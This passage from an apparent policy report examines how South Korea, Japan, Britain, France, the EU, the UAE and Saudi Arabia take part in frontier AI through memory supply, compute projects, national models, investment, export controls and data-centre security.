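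South Korea participates in frontier AI mainly as a supplier to American companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory for American AI processors, and losing it would hold back every large American lab, none of which depends on Motif 3. In October 2025, both companies signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, with a target of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month.

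Memory sales to American labs also help pay for South Korea's attempt to build a competitor, because the profits raise its tax receipts. The 2027 budget is 13.3% larger than the original 2026 budget, and 박 attributes the rise in tax revenue behind it to the strong chip market. South Korea would find it hard to withhold memory to slow frontier AI development while the same sales finance its own AI plans.

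Both memory companies are also exposed to China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. They make the high-bandwidth memory for AI in South Korea, but the Chinese plants produce a large part of their ordinary memory and need American equipment. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the companies' standing permissions to import that equipment. It later approved shipments for 2026, which left the plants dependent on annual US approval.

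South Korea therefore leans towards Washington while trying to keep its Chinese business. It has joined Pax Silica, and even NAVER Cloud, which was disqualified from the sovereignty contest, has moved closer to American industry. NAVER Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was joining the Nemotron Coalition, in which Nvidia and developers from several countries share research, data and compute for open models. Despite the disqualification, the government chose a Naver-led group in September to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

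### Is South Korea racing?

The contest officially aimed at the frontier, but its scoring favoured models that were good enough and easy to use. The new project's stated rivals, by contrast, are the leading Chinese open-weight models, so success would make South Korea a close follower.

The American release of the Mythos preview clearly sped up South Korean policy. Within six months, the government had gone from lending each team about a thousand chips to proposing a multi-trillion-won investment. In racing models, a country that is behind reacts this way to a rival's advance and also cuts corners on safety. The Korean evidence on safety is mixed. The contest tested it, with help from the national AI safety institute in the first round. In the second round, safety was one of seven subjects that shared 15 points, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation'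 of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). If the subjects had equal weight, safety was worth about two points in a hundred. The best team got 13.4 of the 15 points and the average was 13.05, so safety can hardly have decided which teams advanced. LG received credit elsewhere for reliability and risk management.

Evidence that Korean models influence American or Chinese labs is harder to find. Korean coverage of the two projects includes many reactions to American and Chinese models, but no reports of an American or Chinese lab speeding up because of a Korean one. This is weak evidence, since labs rarely explain their release dates and Korean business reporters might not be the first to hear. But the lack of influence is plausible given the difference in size. A lab already competing with Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies would gain little by reacting to the tenth-ranked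 model. That could change if the pooled project produced a model close to the best Chinese one, particularly for Chinese companies that sell cheap alternatives to American AI.

### Japan: models for machines

Japan's public support began more quietly in February 2024, when the economy ministry started GENIAC, a programme that helps domestic developers pay for compute. That year the ministry also subsidised cloud companies such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank to install AI processors. Developers built many of the early models to handle Japanese better than foreign models, which had been trained mostly on English text. This reason for a national model has weakened as the leading foreign models have become fluent in Japanese.

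The present flagship, Noetra, has a narrower goal and more hardware than South Korea's frontier project. Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization selected it to develop models that use images and other sensor data, as well as text, for robots and other machines. Brookings counts 44 investors, including MUFG Bank, and lists Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda among the industrial participants. The project's appeal is Japan's factory data, which outsiders can't easily copy. Companies don't have to hand over this data, because each can do part of a shared model's training on its own premises and exchange only the updates.

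Noetra's main competitor is likely to be Chinese. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about four and a half times as many in operation as Japan, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Brookings. Brookings therefore advises Japan to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. Because this argument is about who controls critical infrastructure, it would justify a reliable model even if that model were worse than Claude at writing proofs or finding software flaws.

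Noetra could use its hardware for more than robotics. Its planned 27,500 Rubin chips are nearly three times as many as South Korea intends to buy for its frontier project. On the same assumptions as before, Noetra could use them to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than four weeks. Japan would still have a newcomer's other disadvantages, but if a crisis persuaded its government to try to build a frontier model, it would not need to order chips first. People worried about new entrants should therefore track what Noetra trains as well as how many chips it owns.

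The smaller laboratories have taken two approaches to working with limited resources. Preferred Networks, which takes part in Noetra's research, has trained its own PLaMo language models from scratch and also designs processors. It comes closer than most companies to the full independence the Korean ministry had in mind, though with far less compute than a frontier lab. Sakana AI, which former Google researchers helped found in Tokyo in 2023, has mostly looked for cheaper ways to combine and direct existing models. Its 2024 system The AI Scientist proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, mainly using American models.

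Sakana's approach could affect the pace of AI development without adding a rival frontier model, because labs with a thousand times its compute could use a good method for automating AI research. Counting national models misses this kind of contribution. But the leading labs already have their own large programmes to automate research, and it would be hard to show that Sakana's work made them move sooner.

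### Rapidus

Japan's biggest public investment is in making chips. Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to bring the most advanced chip manufacturing back to the country, using technology developed with IBM. By spring 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, and a plan announced that November would raise the total to about 2.9 trillion yen, or more than $18 billion. That is over five times the public money proposed for South Korea's frontier model.

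Rapidus reported working prototypes of its two-nanometre transistors in July 2025, from a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, and set 2027 as its date for mass production. TSMC began volume production of the same generation at the end of 2025. Making a working transistor is much easier than running a factory where most chips are good enough to sell, which Rapidus has never done. It also has to find customers willing to move valuable designs from a supplier they trust. Preferred Networks, which agreed in January 2025 to work with Rapidus and Sakura Internet on domestic AI infrastructure, is a possible customer, but its orders alone could not fill the plant.

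Officials justify the cost mainly on economic security grounds, so that Japan would still have advanced chips if a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan. If Rapidus succeeds, it could make a conflict over Taiwan slightly less damaging to the rest of the world, but it would also add to the total supply of AI chips. Neither effect is likely to be large this decade. Rapidus would not give Japan a new chokepoint, because customers could still go to TSMC or Samsung, and the factory needs Dutch lithography machines.

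### SoftBank's money

SoftBank provided about $30 billion of OpenAI's 2025 funding round and completed its payments that December, which gave it about 11% of the company. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. It also co-founded Stargate, the data-centre programme that buys large amounts of Korean memory. The two companies' joint venture sells OpenAI's systems to Japanese businesses.

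Finance does not fit neatly into the four forms of participation, but it is probably Japan's strongest direct influence on the pace of frontier AI. SoftBank's first $30 billion was more than eight times the public investment proposed for the Korean frontier project, and it went to OpenAI, which already knew how to use it. SoftBank supplied most of the money in 2025, and without it OpenAI might have expanded more slowly. By the February 2026 round, OpenAI could probably have replaced SoftBank, since Amazon and Nvidia offered another $80 billion. SoftBank invested as a private company, not as part of a national programme, and the Japanese government cannot direct OpenAI through SoftBank's minority stake.

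Apart from SoftBank's investments, Japan still participates mainly as a supplier, and the government has used that position to slow China. In July 2023 it began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, in step with American restrictions on China. Going much further would be costly, because China has been a major market for Japanese equipment makers, accounting for more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. Japan seems to lean towards Washington more consistently than South Korea does, judging by its partnerships with IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI, but neither country has cut its trade with China further than American policy requires.

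The claim that middle powers speed up the AI race does not fit Japan's own models well. Noetra aims to build adequate, dependable systems for industry, and neither its plans nor the smaller labs' releases have visibly changed any American or Chinese lab's timetable. If Japan has sped up the race, it probably did so by financing and equipping a competitor that was already ahead.

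## Country cases: the United Kingdom, France and the European Union

Britain's biggest contribution to frontier AI, like Japan's, went to an American company. Google bought DeepMind, now one of the world's leading AI labs, in 2014 and kept its headquarters in London. France has no comparable lab, but it has given public money and political support to Mistral, a Paris start-up that trains its own models. The European Union wants to help pay for computing centres that companies like Mistral could use.

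### What Britain kept of DeepMind

British ministers attached no public conditions to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, and they had little power to do so. The law let them intervene in a takeover only on a few grounds, such as national security or media ownership, and few people at the time saw a company that taught software to play Atari games as a security matter. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board and to agree to keep their technology out of military use, but the British state could not enforce those promises. DeepMind then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021, and in 2023 it merged the lab with its American research group, Google Brain.

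Britain therefore kept only the ordinary powers of a host country. It can tax the company, inspect its offices and decide which foreign researchers get visas. Since January 2022 ministers have also been able to block purchases of AI companies on security grounds, an authority that Chatham House recommends to other middle powers. British ministers could probably stop a similar sale today, but the law doesn't let them direct a lab that already belongs to Google.

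DeepMind probably would not have done nearly as well without Google, so Chatham House's view that the sale was a major strategic loss is doubtful. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. By comparison, Britain's current fund for domestic AI companies started at £500 million. An independent DeepMind would probably have found another rich foreign backer or stayed much smaller.

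Google's purchase of DeepMind also affected the race. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology, and Altman had told Musk that someone other than Google should develop it first. In 2016 and 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go players, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called a "Sputnik moment" for China. So a lab that began in a middle power has prompted rivals to act, which no Korean or Japanese model has visibly done. But DeepMind did this with Google's money and computers, and Google's ownership was part of what worried OpenAI's founders, so the case is weak evidence about what an independent national lab would do.

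### British compute and the Burnham government

Britain's main public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. On the assumptions used earlier, it would need about a year and a half for a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update of January 2026 lists a £2 billion commitment to expand the country's compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty Isambards would have about 109,000 such chips, roughly a sixteenth of the capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

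British start-ups want more of this compute than they can get. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the government's investment programme, Sovereign AI, reports over 200 applications in three months for a total of 67 million chip-hours. That would keep every chip in Isambard-AI busy for about 17 months, but it is slightly less than a single training run at the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations would take on H100s.

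The same programme buys shares in companies. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update describes it as a £500 million venture fund, whose first investment went to Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* reports that by June 2026 the fund had made three investments and given compute to six companies. A fund of this size can help a company that makes parts or tools for AI, but it couldn't pay for a frontier lab, which needs billions every year.

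Most of the large private projects depend on American companies. Tech.eu's *UK government announces billions of pounds of AI investment* (2025) lists a £10 billion data-centre campus in South Wales, which Vantage Data Centers is financing and Microsoft has joined. It also lists about £100 million from the chip company Groq and £80 million from the search company Perplexity. Participants in a discussion recorded in the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable* asked how British diplomats could stop such partnerships from draining the country of its intellectual property. Vidya Ramesh, who had studied the question at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted deals to give Britain security and defence benefits as well as compute and talent.

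Chips are also expensive to run in Britain. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that some data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. London still has 80% of the country's working data-centre capacity, and the investment promised to the north-east has yet to arrive. For now, Britain attracts AI companies more for its researchers than for its power supply.

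Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and put chips at the centre of industrial policy. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that Britain should build AI chips at home (The News International, *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*, 2026). The previous government had announced the £1.1 billion for this in June, alongside a strategy for sovereign compute (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). Britain has promising chip designers, such as Fractile and Olix, but no factory that can make the most advanced chips. A successful British AI chip would probably still be made in Taiwan, so the policy could give Britain a useful product but leave it dependent on foreign suppliers.

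*Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives asked in September for over £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. The October package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), was much smaller and focused on security. It gave the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million and paid for chip-design work in Edinburgh, but put £415 million into security, made up of £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. The government seems to be preparing for frontier models built elsewhere, although ministers also say that Britain can't rely entirely on foreign technology.

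### Mistral

Three French researchers, one from DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in 2023. Its first model, released that September, was popular with developers because it had open weights and was small enough to run on a good personal computer. Mistral has since built much larger models, including the open-weight Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. In September 2026 its website listed Medium 3.5 and Small 4 among its newest models, along with systems for reading documents and generating speech. This range suits Mistral's customers in banking and manufacturing, who often need a cheap model for a narrow job.

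In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with the Dutch lithography company ASML as lead investor. A year later it raised another €3 billion at more than €21 billion. Samsung led that round, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, notes that one of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of about €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. But €3 billion is about $3.4 billion, which is less than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025, and Mistral also has to cover salaries, data centres and foreign expansion.

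Mistral's ownership is less European than its image suggests. Its investors include the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, but also Nvidia, the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, and funds that BlackRock manages. None of them appears to control the company, and the September 2026 investors together bought at most a seventh of it. A foreign buyer could still persuade the shareholders to sell, as Google persuaded DeepMind's, though France has strong legal powers to block a takeover and would surely use them.

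In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre south of Paris with about 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. These chips are a little more than twice as fast as H100s, so the site could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three months if it did nothing else. By July, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) counted Mistral's Paris campus among the largest AI data centres in the EU. The campus has about a fiftieth of the capacity OpenAI had in 2025.

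On 3 December 2026, every middle power's open-weight models were at least 93 days behind the frontier, and that minimum is the best single figure for Mistral's gap. The true gap is probably a good deal longer, since South Korea's Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August. Mistral has raised far more money than Motif, so money alone doesn't explain its position.

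### Nuclear power and Gulf money

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and related projects. The Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus of up to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. In May the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia presented a plan for a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

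France has attracted pledges on an American scale, but little of the promised capacity was running by 2026. The partners planned to start building the Fouju site in the second half of 2026 and open it in 2028, so it would have no working chips yet even if it were on schedule. Mistral's site south of Paris is in use, but it draws only around 40 megawatts, about 3% of the power planned for Fouju.

France has the electricity for large AI campuses. Nuclear reactors supply about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 it exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. That is an average of 10 gigawatts, enough for about seven campuses the size of Fouju. The state utility EDF has also offered developers some of its own land with grid connections nearby, which may matter more than the power, since a British project can wait fifteen years for a connection. However, the surplus shrinks on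 cold winter evenings. And if chips are scarcer than power, French electricity mostly affects where the chips run and adds little to the world's total computing capacity.

Gulf money complicates the claim that French compute is sovereign. MGX is also a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre programme, so Abu Dhabi is funding both American AI and the European alternative. Mistral has also announced a partnership with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. A campus at Fouju would be under French law, which is an advantage in a dispute, but one of its main owners would be a foreign government's fund and its processors would come from the United States.

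### Seven gigafactories and a target of 15%

The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven "gigafactories" in July 2026. These are data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, about four times as powerful as the EU's largest today. The plan assumes €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was firmly committed and that the chips would still be American. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026).

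The budget also looks small for the number of chips. Thirty billion euros for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 per chip, including the buildings and power equipment. South Korea has budgeted roughly six times as much per Rubin processor in its frontier project. The two budgets may not cover the same things, but bidders will probably have to choose cheaper chips, find more money or build fewer sites.

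A gigafactory would also be expensive to run. McNeil cites a Commission report that puts EU electricity prices at two or three times those in the United States and China. A gigafactory would therefore need either customers willing to pay extra for European ownership or a permanent subsidy.

On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed the much larger goal of raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). The share is now below 5%, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reported that the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had proposed the same 15% in September. Neither proposal is official policy,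 but the Commission says it will review the envoy's recommendations.

To raise its share of the world's compute from 5% to 15%, Europe has to multiply its own compute by three times the factor by which the world's total grows. The table shows what the target would require over four years if the world's installed total grew about 2.5-fold a year, as sales of computing power have, or at two slower rates.

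| Yearly growth of world compute | World total after four years | European total needed for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 times today's | 15 times today's |
| 2 times | 16 times today's | 48 times today's |
| 2.5 times | 39 times today's | 117 times today's |

The Commission expects the gigafactories to more than double the EU's AI compute. At the fastest rate in the table, the world's total would grow about sixfold in the two years between the call for bids and the planned opening, so the gigafactories alone wouldn't stop Europe's share from falling. Private companies would have to build most of the capacity needed to meet the 15% target. Many of the companies most likely to build it are American, and a Microsoft-owned data centre in Spain would count towards the target but do little to increase European control over compute.

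Snabe accepts that Europe is far behind in developing AI and wants it to lead in using AI in factories, hospitals, transport and farming. The blueprint recommends some European models for research and cybersecurity, and a European company to design chips, but it doesn't treat general-purpose models as Europe's main chance. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the blueprint counts only two notable models from Europe in 2025, Britain included. Ifeng also points out that China has the factories and robots to compete in industrial AI, so Europe may find this contest no easier.

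### What each strategy has bought

Testing has given Britain early information. Cavanaugh and Singer write that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which gave officials time to look for weaknesses in British infrastructure. Britain will also benefit from the October package, in which OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million of model credits to a new biosecurity lab. The companies provide both the access and the credits voluntarily, and could withdraw them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie stresses that Britain had no formal say in who else received Mythos, and that the institute can't compel a company to cooperate or to act on a warning.

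It is hard to find a Google decision about frontier AI that changed because DeepMind is in London. Private conversations may have had effects that outsiders can't see, and having so many experienced researchers nearby must help British officials. But the public record suggests that Britain got its influence from the skill of its testers, whom it could have hired without hosting a frontier lab, though perhaps less easily.

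French support for Mistral gives the country a fallback if Washington cuts off American models. French ministries and companies could keep running Mistral's models on their own machines, and would have a weaker system instead of none. This fallback would lose value over the years because it doesn't secure a supply of new Nvidia chips. Supporting Mistral also gives France almost no influence over how American or Chinese labs train their models, because those labs don't need anything Mistral makes.

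Having a national developer, Mistral, has changed what France asks of regulators. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in calling for companies that make general-purpose models to regulate themselves under codes of conduct. French officials worried openly about burdening Mistral. The campaign only partly succeeded, since the final law did put binding duties on these companies. But a national lab can raise risk in this way without reaching the frontier, because it gives its government a reason to resist safety rules that would also apply to much more powerful foreign models.

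Britain faces this pressure too, even though it leaves building frontier models to others. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful models, and two years later it had not done so. oliritchie describes an argument that Britain should remove regulatory barriers to keep the best possible access to American models. It isn't clear how much this argument explains the delay, but a country that depends on the goodwill of foreign labs also has a reason to regulate them lightly.

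### Signs of racing

British and European politicians often describe AI as a race. One official announcement is titled *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, but its stated aim is the fastest adoption of AI in the G7. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum. The blueprint, which Snabe delivered four months early because AI was moving so fast, is also mostly about using AI. Adopting AI too quickly may cause harm, for example to patients if a hospital rushes in a diagnostic system, but it does not give OpenAI a reason to shorten its safety tests.

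Of the companies that either country controls, Mistral comes closest to racing at the frontier. In its September announcement, it promised to make open-weight AI the technology frontier, and the new money will pay for more training compute. It also argued that customers now care less about who has the most powerful model than about keeping control of their data and infrastructure. That argument makes sense for Mistral, which is at least three months behind the frontier. There is no sign that any leading lab has changed its plans because of Mistral.

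A gigafactory could change that. If Mistral got most of the 100,000 chips at one of the sites, it could complete a 10^26 run in one or two weeks and have enough compute left to run many failed experiments, which a newcomer usually can't do. Mistral might still lack the research knowledge to reach the frontier. But it publishes its weights, so if it came close, European regulators would have to find any dangerous ability before the release.

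## Country cases: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Abu Dhabi's MGX fund is helping to pay for the French campus at Fouju, but the UAE's largest AI project is at home. The Emirati company G42 is building a data centre for OpenAI on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has similar plans through its state-owned AI company, Humain. Both countries also train their own models, though so far they matter to frontier AI mainly as hosts and investors.

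### What the Gulf states offer and receive

The Gulf states offer American companies money, energy, land and speed. A government that controls the land, the power company and a sovereign wealth fund can approve a site quickly. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would cover ten square miles and at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), so American companies could serve them from there with little network delay.

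In return, the Gulf states get American chips and an industry that could replace oil. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Emirati officials want AI to produce 20% of the country's non-oil GDP by 2031. It adds that China can't yet match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale, which gives the United States a strong bargaining position. The UAE had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

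### G42 changes sides

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used to work closely with China, running Huawei equipment in its data centres and holding shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials feared that China could get American technology through G42.

Under American pressure, G42 sold its Chinese investments in November 2023 and removed hardware that had cost up to $2 billion. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. It took a board seat and got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

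The Huawei equipment does seem to have been removed. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had watched it happen, although the company had an interest in saying so. The sale of the investments is less convincing, because they reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. The Emirati state telecoms company e& also kept working with Huawei. One senior official told the researchers that the break with China applied to an "isolated part of our economy".

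### How the American chip rules changed

Since late 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to most Gulf states. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a three-tier system for chip exports worldwide. Close allies could buy freely, China and other rivals could buy almost nothing, and most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. The default cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. The rule also introduced the first American export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

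The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that officials never removed the worldwide licence requirement from the regulations but enforce it only for certain groups of countries. An exporter can therefore send the same chips to Malaysia without a licence, despite the signs of smuggling there. Chinese-owned companies still need a licence wherever they are, as officials confirmed in May 2026, according to Mondaq.

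Individual deals replaced the caps. Two days after announcing the withdrawal, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the launch of the 5-gigawatt campus. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. The first approval for G42 and Humain came that November and was much smaller, covering up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for each company (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

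In July 2026 the Commerce Department let three groups receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Everyone who receives or uses the chips has to be on the approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's military support as a reason for the change, and mentions Operation Epic Fury, in which the UAE helped the United States against Iran. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences.

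G42's deadline is unusual because G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by then. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. This would be a strange result for the UAE's national AI programme, because Abu Dhabi would have the buildings and some of the profits, but the company it created to lead the programme would belong to Americans.

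Critics suspect that money influenced these decisions. According to Senate Democrats, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, four days before Trump's inauguration. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, denied any connection, and no investigation has found improper conduct. If the critics are right, the approvals are weaker evidence that American officials think the chips will be secure.

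### What is planned and what is running

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's data centre directory, lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. The agreement reserves the wider campus for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

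| Project | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, around January 2028 | First 200 megawatts expected in December |
| Whole UAE–US campus, including Stargate | 5 gigawatts, no firm date | Design under review after Iranian attacks |
| Humain and Nvidia | 84 megawatts | First phase due in the fourth quarter |
| Humain and xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |

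On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that Stargate UAE had no working capacity. Epoch expects it to start operating in December, but that date is uncertain because the forecast relies on a satellite image from a year earlier, and a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late and is now also due in December. The first 200 megawatts would hold the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 training run in about eleven days on the assumptions used earlier. The full gigawatt would hold the equivalent of about two million, more than OpenAI had in 2025.

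Humain is smaller and newer. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched it in May 2025, and it hopes to build several gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that some of its AMD systems were working by the end of August. Humain also plans 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

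### Falcon, K2 and Allam

The UAE had an early lead in open-weight models, but it didn't last. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which scored 68.74 on the main public leaderboard for such models, slightly above Meta's Llama 2. In August 2026 no Emirati or Saudi model on the Artificial Analysis index scored higher than South Korea's Motif 3, which scored 47.

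An Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning, in September 2025. They built it on the weights of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, so it would have failed South Korea's sovereignty test. The university has since trained its own base model. Humain's Allam specialises in Arabic. None of these models seems to have put pressure on a leading lab. The Gulf's effect on catastrophic risk depends much more on its data centres.

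### Theft of model weights

To serve users from machines in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to copy a model's weights onto them. Anyone who stole that copy could remove the model's safeguards and run it where OpenAI couldn't monitor it or cut off access. The thief could be a Chinese spy or the host itself. According to the CSIS study, G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a company that took part in the Emirati government's covert hacking of journalists and activists.

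Defenders answer that a data centre in Abu Dhabi can be as secure as one in Texas. When the CSIS researchers toured a G42 site in late 2024, they found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that it met normal American commercial standards. But they doubted that such standards would be enough in either country as models improved and state hackers tried harder. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, so fewer employees could copy them, though this may not stop a government with unlimited, unsupervised access to the machines.

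No one has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights from a Gulf data centre, but this is weak evidence of security because the largest site has not yet opened. The January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of such weights, and the July 2026 rule does not replace that control. OpenAI can therefore largely decide for itself whether to keep its newest models out of Abu Dhabi. Running only older models there would remove much of the danger, because a thief would get a model similar to those anyone can already download.

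### Diversion of chips to China

China could benefit from Gulf chips by smuggling them or renting time on them over the internet. Smuggling from a large campus would be hard to hide, since a rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne and an inspector can count the racks. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Remote access is harder to control because the chips never move, and American export rules mostly govern deliveries of hardware.

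G42's defenders point to its controls on customers. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check for illegal use of its clusters. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argues that the July rule strengthens AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). But in April the State Department still described G42 and its partners as "exploring" the monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Nobody outside the two governments and the companies can check whether the system works yet, or how well.

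The critics' most serious evidence is a Financial Times report, cited by the Senate Democrats, that American intelligence had found G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. Helberg replied that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Both the report and his reply could be true, because the report concerned conduct during the Biden years.

Diversion matters less now that the United States allows some sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption against selling certain advanced chips there with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reports that approvals followed. The remaining worry is chips that China can't buy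 legally. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where such chips are. That would help against smuggling but wouldn't stop a Chinese customer from renting the chips under another company's name.

### Attack during a regional war

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also a target.

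According to The Straits Times, the UAE now plans to spread most of the campus over several sites. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and data centres inside mountains. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned. These measures could well protect a data centre from a few drones, but they would add costs that a site in Texas doesn't have.

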